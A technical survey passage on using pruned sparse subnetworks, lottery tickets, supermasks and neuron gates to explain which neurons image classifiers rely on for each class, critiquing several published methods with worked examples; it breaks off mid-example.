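# Sparse subnetworks as explanations of which neurons a trained network relies on for each class

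## Winning tickets, masks and what a class expert would be

A sparse subnetwork is what remains of a neural network after most of its connections or neurons are deleted. Trained networks can still work after a surprising amount of this deletion, called *pruning*, and engineers use it to reduce the memory and computation they need. Some researchers also use the remaining subnetwork to explain which parts the original network relied on. If a network that sorts photographs into ten classes still works with a tenth of its parts, perhaps it relied on those parts before pruning. And if pruning for cats alone leaves different parts than pruning for trucks alone, perhaps some neurons are experts for cats and others for trucks.

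Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier takes an image, computes a number called the *class score* for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Layers of *hidden neurons* sit between the pixels and the scores. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation* for that image. Convolutional networks slide one small set of weights across the whole image to produce a map of activations, called a *channel*, which counts as one neuron. Training starts from random weights and improves them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small corrections, each computed from a few randomly chosen examples.

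### Masks for weights and masks for neurons

Let θ be the full list of weights and f(x; θ) the scores the network gives image x. A *mask* m is a list with a zero or a one for each weight. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so f(x; m ⊙ θ) gives the scores from the same network with some of its weights held at zero. For example, if θ = (0.8, −0.1, 0.3) and m = (1, 0, 1), the pruned weights are (0.8, 0, 0.3). The *sparsity* of a mask is its share of zeros, so a mask with 90% sparsity keeps 10% of the weights.

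A mask of this sort treats every connection separately. A neuron mask has one entry per neuron, and a zero removes the neuron with all its connections. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) compares the two kinds, usually called unstructured pruning for single connections and structured pruning for whole neurons or channels. The best-known results concern single connections, which makes it hard to learn about neurons from them.

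### The lottery ticket experiments

Before 2018, researchers commonly found that a pruned network works well if it keeps its trained weights but trains badly if restarted from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, avoided this problem with a procedure called *iterative magnitude pruning*, which works as follows.

1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and keep a copy of them.
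2. Train the network.
3. Among the weights that still survive, find the smallest 20% or so by absolute value and set their mask entries to zero.
4. Put every other surviving weight back to its value in θ₀.
5. Train again from there, with the pruned weights fixed at zero, and repeat until the network is as sparse as one wants.

Each pruning round requires a full training run. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the sparsity after i rounds as 1 − (1 − p)^i, where p is the share of the remaining weights removed in each round. At 20% a round, three rounds leave about 51% of the weights, seven leave 21% and fifteen leave 3.5%.

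A *winning ticket* is a subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) that, when trained alone, reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random weights contains a winning ticket much smaller than itself. The name compares the random draw of the starting weights to a lottery.

Frankle and Carbin began with a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one per pixel, then 300 and 100 hidden neurons, then 10 scores. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket reached its lowest error on held-out validation images 38% earlier than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. Its performance fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights remained. They found a stronger version of the same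 pattern in three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Those tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks, their best accuracy was 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher, and they stayed more accurate until about 2% of the weights remained. Each ticket used one mask for all ten classes, and tickets for single classes came in later work.

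For interpreting the mask, the most important result is the control experiment, which kept the mask but gave the surviving weights new random starting values. With these new values, the digit network began to lose accuracy at 21.1% of its weights, whereas the ticket with its original values kept its accuracy down to 2.9%. So the pattern of connections cannot explain the ticket's success without the starting values. In the convolutional networks, masks with new starting values did no better than random masks of the same size. The mask alone is therefore a weak candidate for explaining which neurons a network relies on.

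Tickets were harder to find in larger networks. Frankle and Carbin found them in two deeper networks only after lowering the learning rate (the size of SGD's corrections) or raising it gradually at the start of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared the pruned networks with both kinds of control. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with surviving weights reset to their initial values.

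| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Magnitude pruning | Random mask | Pruning mask, fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, MNIST | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate, CIFAR-10 | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-20, standard settings, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| VGG-16, standard settings, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 |

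At standard settings, ResNet-20 has no winning ticket, because the pruned network scores three points below the full network and no better than a random mask. To fix this, Frankle and colleagues proposed *rewinding*, which resets the surviving weights to their values from a little way into training instead of their initial values. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, got matching subnetworks of ResNet-20 by rewinding to step 2,000, and of the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) by rewinding to step 5,000. Researchers now use "winning ticket" for these rewound subnetworks too.

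### Masks on untrained weights

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested masks without retraining the network. They trained a network, made a mask that kept the weights that ended up large, and applied it to the network's initial weights. This raised accuracy on MNIST from about 10%, which is chance, to nearly 40%. Keeping only the weights that ended up large and had not changed sign gave 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. When they also replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign, accuracy reached up to 86% and 41%.

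They called such masks *supermasks*, then searched for the best ones by gradient descent on the mask, keeping the weights frozen at their random values. This gave an accuracy of 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Using signed constants as weights and rescaling the surviving ones raised these figures to 98.0% and 76.5%, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for ordinary training of the same networks. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a later ImageNet result, in which a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 contained a subnetwork as accurate as a trained ResNet-34.

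Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training. Magnitude pruning tends to zero out weights that training was already moving toward zero, so the mask does part of what SGD would have done. This is a serious concern for using subnetworks as explanations, because a search over masks can build a good classifier out of random weights. When someone fits a mask to a *trained* network and the remaining subnetwork classifies well, some of that accuracy may come from fitting the mask.

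Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, judge that the evidence strongly favours the lottery ticket hypothesis but that it has little practical use, because the dense network must be trained before the ticket can be found. They quote Jonathan Frankle, who said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should be working on lottery tickets. The search has become faster since then. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-20 with 99.3% of its weights removed, found in 7.9 minutes. Pruning with rewinding took 95.2 minutes and reached 68.3%. The advantage over rewinding is clearest at such extreme sparsities. Search time matters if tickets are meant to save computation, but it has little bearing on whether they explain anything.

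### Why surviving weights do not single out neurons

The digit network has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights and 400 hidden neurons. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights keeps about 9,600, an average of about 24 per hidden neuron. Every neuron may therefore survive a pruning that removes 96% of the weights, in which case the mask doesn't single out any neurons.

Frankle and Carbin examined how the surviving weights were distributed across neurons. Each neuron kept roughly the same fraction of its incoming weights as its layer did overall. With 3.6% of weights remaining, that would be about 28 of 784 for a neuron in the first hidden layer and 11 of 300 for one in the second. In networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, some neurons kept far more outgoing weights than others. This difference may reflect how useful each neuron is for classifying the digits overall, but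 it doesn't show which neurons matter for each digit.

In convolutional layers, a weight mask can turn into something like a neuron mask, depending on the pruning method. Paganini and Forde found that weight pruning with resetting removed whole input channels in the second layer of a small convolutional network for MNIST, although the method did not require this. The effect disappeared when they kept training the surviving weights without resetting them. It is doubtful that the surviving channels are especially important, because when Paganini and Forde pruned whole channels on purpose, choosing them by weight size was only marginally better than choosing them at random. They suggest that the channels may be largely redundant, or that their order of importance is not reflected in weight size.

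Comparing masks calls for a measure of overlap. The usual one is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of elements that both masks keep, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two masks each keep 10 of 100 neurons and have 5 in common, their Jaccard index J is 5/15, or about 0.33. The baseline for comparison is the overlap expected by chance. Two random masks that each keep 10 of 100 neurons share one on average, which gives a J of about 0.05. If they each keep 90, they share 81 on average and J is about 0.82, so high overlap between lightly pruned networks is expected by chance. Some papers, including *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020), report the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, instead.

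By this measure, tickets are far from unique. Paganini and Forde pruned networks with identical starting weights by different methods and got subnetworks of similar accuracy with little or no overlap. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a pretrained language model also contains many sparse subnetworks adequate for a further round of reinforcement learning, and that sampling enough of its parameters at random reliably yields one. If several disjoint sets of parts are adequate, the survival of one set is poor evidence that the network depends on it.

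A mask identifies neurons by their position in a layer, which is an accident of the random start. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so "keep number 17" means nothing in a network that started from other weights. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, suspected that this is why tickets fail with fresh weights. They trained two dense networks from different starts, matched up the neurons that behave alike, reordered the first network's mask accordingly and used it to train the second. On CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, ResNet-20 reached 91.15% accuracy with the mask on its own weights, 88.68% with the mask moved over unchanged, and 89.38% with the reordered mask. Reordering therefore recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. They note that their matching is only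 approximate, and it worked better in wider networks. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, found in a toy model that the same feature often moves to a different row of the weight matrix when the ticket is retrained.

Paul and colleagues' account of what a ticket's mask carries doesn't involve individual neurons. If each weight is one axis of a very large space, a mask defines a flat slice of that space in which all the pruned coordinates are zero. When pruning succeeds, the slice cuts through the region of good solutions around the last one found, and SGD can get back to that region from the rewound weights. On this account, the mask carries information about where an optimiser should search, which leaves open what any neuron does in the finished network.

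### Trainable, sufficient or in use

Much of the confusion about subnetworks comes from treating three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. A subnetwork is *trainable* if it reaches the full network's accuracy when reset and trained alone. It is *sufficient* if it gives the right answers with its weights unchanged and the rest of the network switched off. It is *in use* if the intact network uses it to compute its scores. An explanation of what a trained network relies on has to show that the subnetwork is in use.

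Supermasks show that a subnetwork can be sufficient for a task even if the full network doesn't use it. An untrained network that classifies 10% of digits correctly contains a subnetwork that classifies 95% correctly. The full network is only guessing, so it isn't using this subnetwork; the other weights swamp its contribution. The reverse is also possible. The full network would regularly use a neuron that only separates cats from dogs, but that neuron couldn't classify anything by itself.

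Winning tickets are evidence of trainability. The retrained ticket acquired its final weights without the rest of the network, so strictly it is a different network from the one to be explained. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights. If so, the ticket might be the part of the full network that learned the task. Later evidence on how close the ticket's solution is to the full network's is mixed. Paul and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, the error rises along the straight line in weight space between the least pruned and the sparsest successful solutions. Adnan and colleagues found that the rise between dense and sparse solutions stays small after correcting for the way averaged weights shrink the activations. Even if Adnan and colleagues are right, two networks can lie in the same region of good solutions and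 still use their neurons differently.

### Tests for a class expert

The direct way to test whether a trained network uses a neuron is *ablation*, which means switching the neuron off and seeing what changes. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this by holding the neuron's activation at zero and leaving all the weights unchanged. In convolutional networks, they ablated a whole channel at a time.

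A *class expert* would be a neuron, or a small group of neurons, that the network relies on for one class and hardly at all for the others. It must respond more strongly to images of its class than to other images, and ablating it must make the network fail on that class but not on the others. Suppose that a network recognises 92% of trucks, and that ablating one truck-selective neuron lowers this to 40% while accuracy on every other class changes by less than a point. That neuron is a truck expert. If accuracy on the other classes falls to 50% as well, the neuron is important but not an expert. If accuracy doesn't fall on any class, the later layers either don't use the neuron's strong response to trucks or get the same information elsewhere. Morcos and colleagues found many such neurons, which were highly selective but could be removed with almost no damage.

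For selectivity they introduced an index that later work has widely adopted. Take the neuron's average activation for each class over the test images (in a channel, average over the map first). Call the highest of these averages μ_max, and the mean over all the other classes μ_rest. Then

class selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if the neuron's average response is the same for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one class. A neuron that averages 3.0 on trucks and 0.5 on the other nine classes scores 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

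Both low and high scores on the index can mislead. Morcos and colleagues note that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score, however useful it may be. A neuron can also get a high score while responding equally to two classes. For example, a neuron that averages 3.0 on trucks, 3.0 on cars and 0 on the other eight classes has a μ_rest of 3.0/9, or 0.33, and an index of 0.80. This is higher than the index of the truck neuron above, although the neuron's average activation does not distinguish trucks from cars.

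The definition allows small groups because neurons can be redundant. If two neurons play the same role in recognising trucks, removing either one changes little, but removing both lowers accuracy on trucks. How large a group can be and still count as an "expert" is a matter of judgement. The question becomes pressing if networks spread each feature over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

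## Finding a subnetwork for each class in a trained network

A class expert may be a group of neurons, and a network has too many groups to ablate them all. The 400 hidden neurons of the digit network form about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ groups of ten. Researchers therefore use gradient descent to search for the right group, as Zhou and colleagues did for supermasks, but in a network whose weights are already trained. They run a separate search for each image or class, then compare the masks.

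### Fitting gates to frozen weights

The trained weights θ stay fixed throughout. Each hidden neuron j gets a *gate* g_j, a number that multiplies its activation before the next layer receives it. If every gate is 1, the network works as before, and setting one gate to 0 ablates that neuron. The search adjusts the gates to minimise

D(f(x; θ), f(x; θ, g)) + γ Σ_j |g_j|

where D measures how far the gated network's output is from the original output. The second term is a sparsity penalty, and γ sets its price. Lowering a gate by 0.1 saves 0.1γ, so the search keeps lowering a gate as long as the damage to the output costs less than that. Gates on neurons that make little difference end up at or near 0. A threshold then turns the gates into a mask, keeping the neurons whose gates lie above it.

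If the output stayed close to the original, the surviving subnetwork is sufficient for the images used in the search, but the original network may not rely on it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) reports that such a mask can even select dead neurons, whose output for the image is zero in the original network.

### Distillation guided routing

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, fit the gates to a single image. They call the method *distillation guided routing*, after distillation, the practice of training a small network to copy a larger one's output. Every channel has a gate, λ_k is the list of gates in layer k, and Λ is the list for the whole network. The objective is

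minimise over Λ: L(f_θ(x), f_θ(x; Λ)) + γ Σ_k ‖λ_k‖₁, with no gate below 0

Here ‖λ_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gates in layer k. L is the cross-entropy −Σ_i p_i log q_i, where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the full network and the gated network give class i. For a given p, L is smallest when q equals p. L does not depend on the true label, so if the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the gates have to preserve the answer "dog", as an explanation of the network should.

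All gates start at 1, and the search takes 30 steps on the same image with γ = 0.05. Among the settings that leave the top class unchanged, it keeps the one with the lowest loss. If there is none, it resets every gate to 1. With the learning rate and momentum that Wang and colleagues report, the penalty alone needs 29 of the 30 steps to bring a gate from 1 to 0. A channel that only slightly affects the output can therefore remain in the subnetwork because the search ended before its gate reached 0.

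Wang and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, which has about 4,000 channels, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The gates kept 13.5% of the channels on average, or roughly 550 per image. The paper calls this figure the sparsity, but by the definition given earlier, the sparsity is 86.5%. Accuracy stayed at 70.79% because the selection rule guarantees it. Top-five accuracy, which measures how often the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, is more informative, and it fell only from 90.0% to 88.5%. For comparison, they pruned greedily, removing the 2% of channels with the weakest activations, then the next 2%, until the top class changed. This kept 89% of the channels. The gap exaggerates the advantage of gates, since greedy pruning stops the first time the top class changes and cannot strengthen the channels that remain.

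They then switched off the 1% of each image's selected channels that had the largest gates, about five channels, in the full network. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84%. This is good evidence that the full network uses those channels for that image. It doesn't show that the channels are specific to the image's class, because they might be just as important for images of other classes.

To compare paths by class, Wang and colleagues group images with similar gate values, one layer at a time, and score how well the groups match the true classes. The match improves steadily with depth. In the upper layers, images of the same class tend to have similar gates, even though the search did not use labels.

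Plain activations show the same kind of pattern, however. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) recorded only which neurons in a layer were on for each MNIST digit. In a trained network, these on/off patterns formed clear clusters by digit, and a nearest-neighbour rule could classify digits from them. An untrained network showed no such structure. Clusters of gates may therefore reflect which neurons are active rather than which ones matter. But Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that gates capture something that activations miss. They grouped images within a class by gates and by activations from the last pooling layer, then asked people which grouping looked more consistent. The gates were favoured in 52% of answers and the activations in 22%.

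The groupings within a class also complicate the idea that each class has one path. Images of tench, a freshwater fish, fell into three main groups: fish lying on their side, anglers holding a fish, and a remainder of difficult images. An expert for "tench" might combine one set of channels for fish with another for anglers.

### Choices that change the mask

Masking neurons and masking weights can lead to opposite conclusions about whether two classes share part of a network. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare a neuron to a wire. Two tasks can send signals along the same wire while using different weights to compute them. Their neuron masks would then overlap completely at that neuron, while their weight masks would not overlap there. A weight mask can separate two classes without singling out any neuron, so it is less direct evidence for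 a class expert.

Methods also differ in the values they allow a gate to take. Csordás and colleagues allow only 0 and 1, because any other value rescales the weights and may change what the network computes. Wang and colleagues allow values as high as 10, to compensate for the removed channels. A gate of 1.2, for example, makes a channel's signal a fifth stronger, so some of the gated network's success comes from adjusting the original network. This is a milder form of the problem with supermasks.

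A search over a whole class minimises an average over its images, so it may drop a channel that only a minority of them need, such as the angler photographs. A search over a single angler photograph would find that channel, but may also keep channels that matter only for that photograph's background.

The search also needs a target, which can be the original network's output probabilities or the true labels. Matching the original probabilities preserves the network's mistakes. Using the true labels can correct them, so the subnetwork may become more accurate than the network it is supposed to explain.

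Leaving out images of other classes is the most damaging choice. For example, suppose a network has two classes, truck and cat, and three hidden neurons: h₁ responds to wheels, h₂ responds to fur, and h₃ outputs 1 for every image. The truck score is h₁ + 0.5h₃ and the cat score is h₂. A truck with activations (2, 0, 1) scores 2.5 for truck and 0 for cat. A cat with activations (0, 2, 1) scores 0.5 for truck and 2 for cat, so the network classifies both correctly.

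If the mask is chosen using only images of trucks, it can keep h₃ and remove the other two neurons, including the wheel neuron. Every image then scores 0.5 for truck and 0 for cat, so the subnetwork always answers "truck". This satisfies the search because the subnetwork classifies 100% of trucks correctly with a single neuron, even though that neuron does not distinguish trucks from cats.

Requiring the subnetwork to match the full network's probabilities makes the search less likely to select neurons that favor "truck" for every image. The full network gives the truck a probability of 92%, whereas h₃ alone gives it 62% and h₁ alone 88%, so h₁ is the closer match. In a large network, though, many neurons that each slightly raise the truck score for every image could together reach the full network's probability. The risk is greatest when the search uses a single image, because no other image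 requires a different answer. The remedy is to include images of other classes in the search, or at least to test the finished subnetwork on them.

### Architecture disentanglement and the one-class trap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, fitted one neuron mask per class, using images of that class only. They did this for four networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on ImageNet and on Place365, a collection of photographs of places. Each gate μ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at a random value. For a neuron with activation r, the objective contains

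β(μr)² + (r − μr)²

The first term penalises the signal the gate lets through, and the second penalises changes to the original activation. The objective sums both terms over all neurons and adds the cross-entropy for the class's label. After the search, gates above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

These two terms do little to separate neurons. Together they equal r²(βμ² + (1 − μ)²), which is smallest at μ = 1/(1 + β) whatever the activation is. Alone, they would push every active neuron's gate towards this same value, so most of the difference between gates has to come from the label term. If a neuron's activation is zero for every image of the class, the objective doesn't move its gate from the random starting value, so the mask keeps this inactive neuron if that value is above 0.5.

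Hu and colleagues tested each class subnetwork only on images of its own class. On ImageNet, the full networks recognised most classes with 70% to 90% accuracy, and the subnetworks raised this to between 90% and 100%. On Place365, accuracy rose from between 40% and 70% to above 90%. They take these gains as evidence that each subnetwork belongs to its class, but acknowledge that the subnetworks can output their class whatever image they receive. A network that always answers "goldfish" would score 100% on this test, so the accuracies are no evidence that the masks found goldfish neurons.

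To address this, they joined four photographs of different classes into one image and checked where each subnetwork's strongest activations fell. A subnetwork with no preference would put about a quarter of them on the photograph of its own class. In VGG-16, the share on that photograph began to rise at the eighth layer and peaked in the last two. In ResNet-50 it peaked at the sixteenth layer, before the end of the network, and in DenseNet-121 it stayed fairly low throughout. This is better evidence because the other classes are in the picture. However, it shows where the surviving channels respond, not whether the network relies on them, and Morcos and colleagues had already found that highly selective neurons can be dispensable.

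Two random masks that each keep a share p of the neurons have a Jaccard similarity of about p/(2 − p), so a high overlap between the masks for two classes doesn't by itself show that the classes share features. In VGG-16, the similarity between classes was above about 0.9 in the first seven layers and then declined. Hu and colleagues conclude that classes share early features and separate later, which may be right. But random masks that kept 85% of the channels would also have an overlap of 0.74, the average that Hu and colleagues report for most pairs of ImageNet classes in VGG-16.

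Comparing pairs of classes avoids some of this difficulty. When VGG-16 misclassified an ImageNet photograph, the mask for the correct class had an average overlap of 0.79 with the mask for the predicted class, compared with 0.74 with the masks for the remaining classes. The overlap with the predicted class was higher in all four networks on both datasets, by 1.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The masks most similar to the one for bulbuls, a family of songbirds, were those for coucals, robins and jays. These results suggest that the masks carry some information about classes, but the differences are small.

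### Counting false alarms

Using each subnetwork as a yes/no classifier and testing it on every class shows whether it also accepts images of other classes. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports this test for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The method ranks neurons by their contribution to a class, calculated from activations and gradients, and keeps only the most important ones in the upper layers, leaving 90% fewer neurons there. On average, the subnetworks accepted 98.6% of images of their own class and 11.0% of images of other classes.

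These subnetworks do distinguish their class, since one that accepted every image would score 100% on both counts. They are still much cruder than the full classifier. With 1,000 test images in each of ten classes, a truck subnetwork at these rates would correctly label 986 trucks but also label 990 other images as trucks, so about half of its positive labels would be wrong. A ten-class network with 93.7% accuracy, like the VGG-16 in the earlier table, wrongly assigns only 0.7% of other images to a given class on average. The subnetworks identify more of their own class partly because they accept images more readily.

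*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports a stronger result on ImageNet and calls the subnetworks it extracts "class-specific experts". It starts from a layer of VGG-16 with 4,096 neurons and selects those with the greatest influence on one class. As little as 1% of the layer, about 41 neurons, could match the original network's F₁ score. This score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it, and R is the share of the class's images that are assigned to it. If one test image in a thousand belongs to the class, assigning every image to it gives an F₁ of only 0.002.

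This shows that a small group of neurons can be enough to recognise a class, but the definition of a class expert requires more. Other neurons in the layer might be able to replace these 41, or the 41 might be used to recognise twenty classes.

### Masks that leave out one class

For a given class, Csordás and colleagues looked for the weights that are unnecessary for classifying the other nine, rather than the weights necessary for that class.

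The method gives each weight i a number l_i and keeps that weight with probability σ(l_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−l_i)), which starts at 0.9. At each step it draws several random binary masks, usually between four and eight, and measures the loss on the chosen task. Because a choice between 0 and 1 has no slope for gradient descent to follow, the method computes the output with the binary masks but updates l_i using the slope of a smooth approximation. A penalty of α Σ l_i pushes the probabilities down, and the final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

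The first test of the method used networks that add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A mask for the first sum left accuracy on it at 100% and cut accuracy on the second to 1%, which is chance. Inverting the mask removes exactly the weights it had kept. In a recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps, the inverted mask gave 2% accuracy on the first sum and 100% on the second. In a plain feedforward network, it gave 20% and 94%. Inversion can only work this well when the two tasks share hardly any weights, so the masks had isolated two nearly independent subnetworks, each necessary as well as sufficient for its sum.

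Another experiment shows how differences in mask size can distort comparisons. A network that could both add and multiply used 3.8 times as many weights for multiplication as for addition. Even if every addition weight also served multiplication, the Jaccard similarity would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the overlap by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 1 if all the addition weights were shared.

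For image classes, they trained a small convolutional network and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They fitted one mask on all ten classes and ten more that each left out a different class, then tested every mask on all ten classes. The last layer's mask always came from the ten-class search, so that the nine-class searches couldn't simply disconnect the missing class's output. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while the other classes lost little. When the search left out aeroplanes, the masked network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

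Of the mask experiments on image classes, this one comes closest to the test for a class expert, because removing weights from a trained network damaged one class and largely spared the rest. Csordás and colleagues conclude that some weights are solely responsible for single classes. However, the experiment has the reverse of the one-class trap. If the search uses no aeroplane images, it doesn't penalise a network for never answering "aeroplane". Removing weights that raise the aeroplane score can even lower the loss, because the network then mistakes fewer birds for aeroplanes. Fixing the last layer's mask blocks only the easiest way of suppressing that answer. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the search suppressing the excluded class, rather than from the removal of weights that only that class used.

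### Task subnetworks in reinforcement learning

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) applied similar weight masks to a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For each possible action, it estimates the total reward to come, called the action's *Q-value*. Extra inputs specify the task. When the vehicle should find a crab, for example, the crab input is 1 and the inputs for other species are 0. Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler network that collects coloured objects on a grid.

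They fitted one mask per task by minimising

(Q − Q_masked)² + λ Σ_i σ(l_i)

averaged over many states of the environment. The one-class trap is weaker here. Q-values change from state to state, so a subnetwork with a constant output cannot match them.

The masks were almost identical. Pruning removed 12.8% of the weights in the grid network and 33.4% in the underwater network. Of the weights that survived for at least one task, 96.8% and 98.2%, respectively, were common to all tasks, and 1.6% and 1.5% belonged to a single task. Light pruning cannot explain this much overlap, because four random masks that each keep 87% of the weights would have about 58% in common.

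Even the small task-specific share overstates how specialised the networks are. Weights leading from the task inputs make up 81% of it in the grid network and 85% in the underwater network. During the crab task the shell input is always 0, so its weights cannot affect the output and the penalty removes them. They can be useful only to the shell mask, regardless of how the rest of the network works. Excluding all weights from the task inputs, the task-specific share is about 0.3% of the surviving weights in the grid network and 0.2% in the underwater network.

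The underwater result is weak evidence because the full network had learned a poor policy whose performance was similar on every task. Most of the grid subnetworks did best on their own task, as expected if the masks had found something task-specific, but the one for blue objects did not do so consistently. High sharing also fits an earlier conclusion by Csordás and colleagues that tasks share weights mainly when they share inputs and outputs. Finding a crab and finding a shell use the same sensors and controls. Classes in an image classifier share inputs but have separate outputs, so the result may not carry over to them.

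### What a refitted last layer can show

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) investigated whether a network handles shape and colour with different neurons. They used a coloured version of MNIST in which digits 0 to 4 have one label and digits 5 to 9 have another. Digits with one label are red and digits with the other are green, except in 10% of cases, so a network can get most answers right from colour alone.

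Li and colleagues trained a classifier with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer and froze everything up to and including that layer. They replaced the final layer with two new ones, trained to report the digit's group and its colour. A penalty on the absolute size of the new weights pushed most of them to zero. Only 4 of the 32 neurons remained in use, with neurons 1, 10 and 27 used for the digit and neuron 14 for colour. They conclude that different neurons model the two features, and that this validates their assumption of separate subnetworks.

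The procedure resembles one in *Net2Vec* (2018), which trained weights to detect a concept from all the channels in a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. It then kept the channels with the largest weights and fitted new weights to those alone. Both methods show what one can *decode* from a few neurons, meaning what a newly trained layer can predict from their activations. The new layer replaces the neurons' original outgoing weights, which are the only record of how the network used those neurons. A gate leaves the original weights in place, or at most rescales each neuron's weights by a single factor.

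Because of this difference, the new layer can leave out neurons that the original network used and include neurons that it did not. Suppose that neurons A and B both respond to colour, B at 90% of A's strength, and that the original final layer gives them equal weights. B then supplies 47% of the original network's colour signal. But A can provide the same signal with a smaller weight, so the penalty reduces B's weight in the new layer to zero. Suppose also that neuron C responds to colour more strongly than A, but that its original outgoing weight is zero. The new layer would include C, although the original network's answers never depended on it.

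Li and colleagues acknowledge that hidden layers encode knowledge the network doesn't directly use for its task, so an ablation test would help show whether the network uses their four neurons. One could restore the original final layer, switch off neuron 14, and see whether changing a digit from red to green still changes the network's answer.

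## Whether a pruned subnetwork is the one the network uses

Pruning changes the activations of the remaining neurons, because each activation depends on the layer before it. A neuron that was inactive in the intact network can become active once the inputs suppressing it are removed. The subnetwork may then preserve the original output by relying on neurons that the original network did not use to produce it. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues raised this objection in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* and tested several pruning methods for the problem, including distillation guided routing.

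### Dead neurons that pruning switches on

Their argument concerns networks with ReLU, which replaces a neuron's negative sums with zero. They interpret a positive activation as a sign that a feature is present in the image, and a zero as a sign that it is missing. A neuron with zero activation contributes nothing to the network's output. If the same neuron is active in the subnetwork, pruning created that activity.

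To show how far this can go, they wrote a greedy pruning algorithm that deliberately finds the wrong neurons:

1. For each remaining neuron, estimate how much the output would change if the neuron's activation were zero.
2. Remove the neurons with the smallest estimates, but skip any neuron whose estimate is exactly zero.
3. Repeat on the smaller network until it is sparse enough.

This algorithm removes weakly active neurons and keeps dead ones, whereas an ordinary algorithm would remove the dead ones first because removing them has no effect. Each removal changes the inputs to later layers, which activates some of the dead neurons, and these gradually come to determine the output.

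Khakzar and colleagues ran the comparison on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, at 90% sparsity. About 69% of the neurons the greedy algorithm selected were dead in the intact network. The share was about 8% for distillation guided routing when every gate started at 1. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the subnetworks moved further from the originally active neurons.

The 69% figure shows only what can happen, because the algorithm was built to fail. The 8% figure is better evidence about published subnetworks, and it is fairly reassuring for Wang and colleagues, who started their gates at 1. Hu and colleagues started theirs at random, so their class masks may contain more dead neurons. But a low share of dead neurons is not enough to show that a mask is right, because an active neuron can still have no effect on the output.

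### A network with four neurons

A small example shows both problems. Let a and b be the activations of two neurons in one layer, both equal to 1. The next layer has two neurons, and the output y is their sum:

u = ReLU(b), v = ReLU(a − 1.5b), y = u + v

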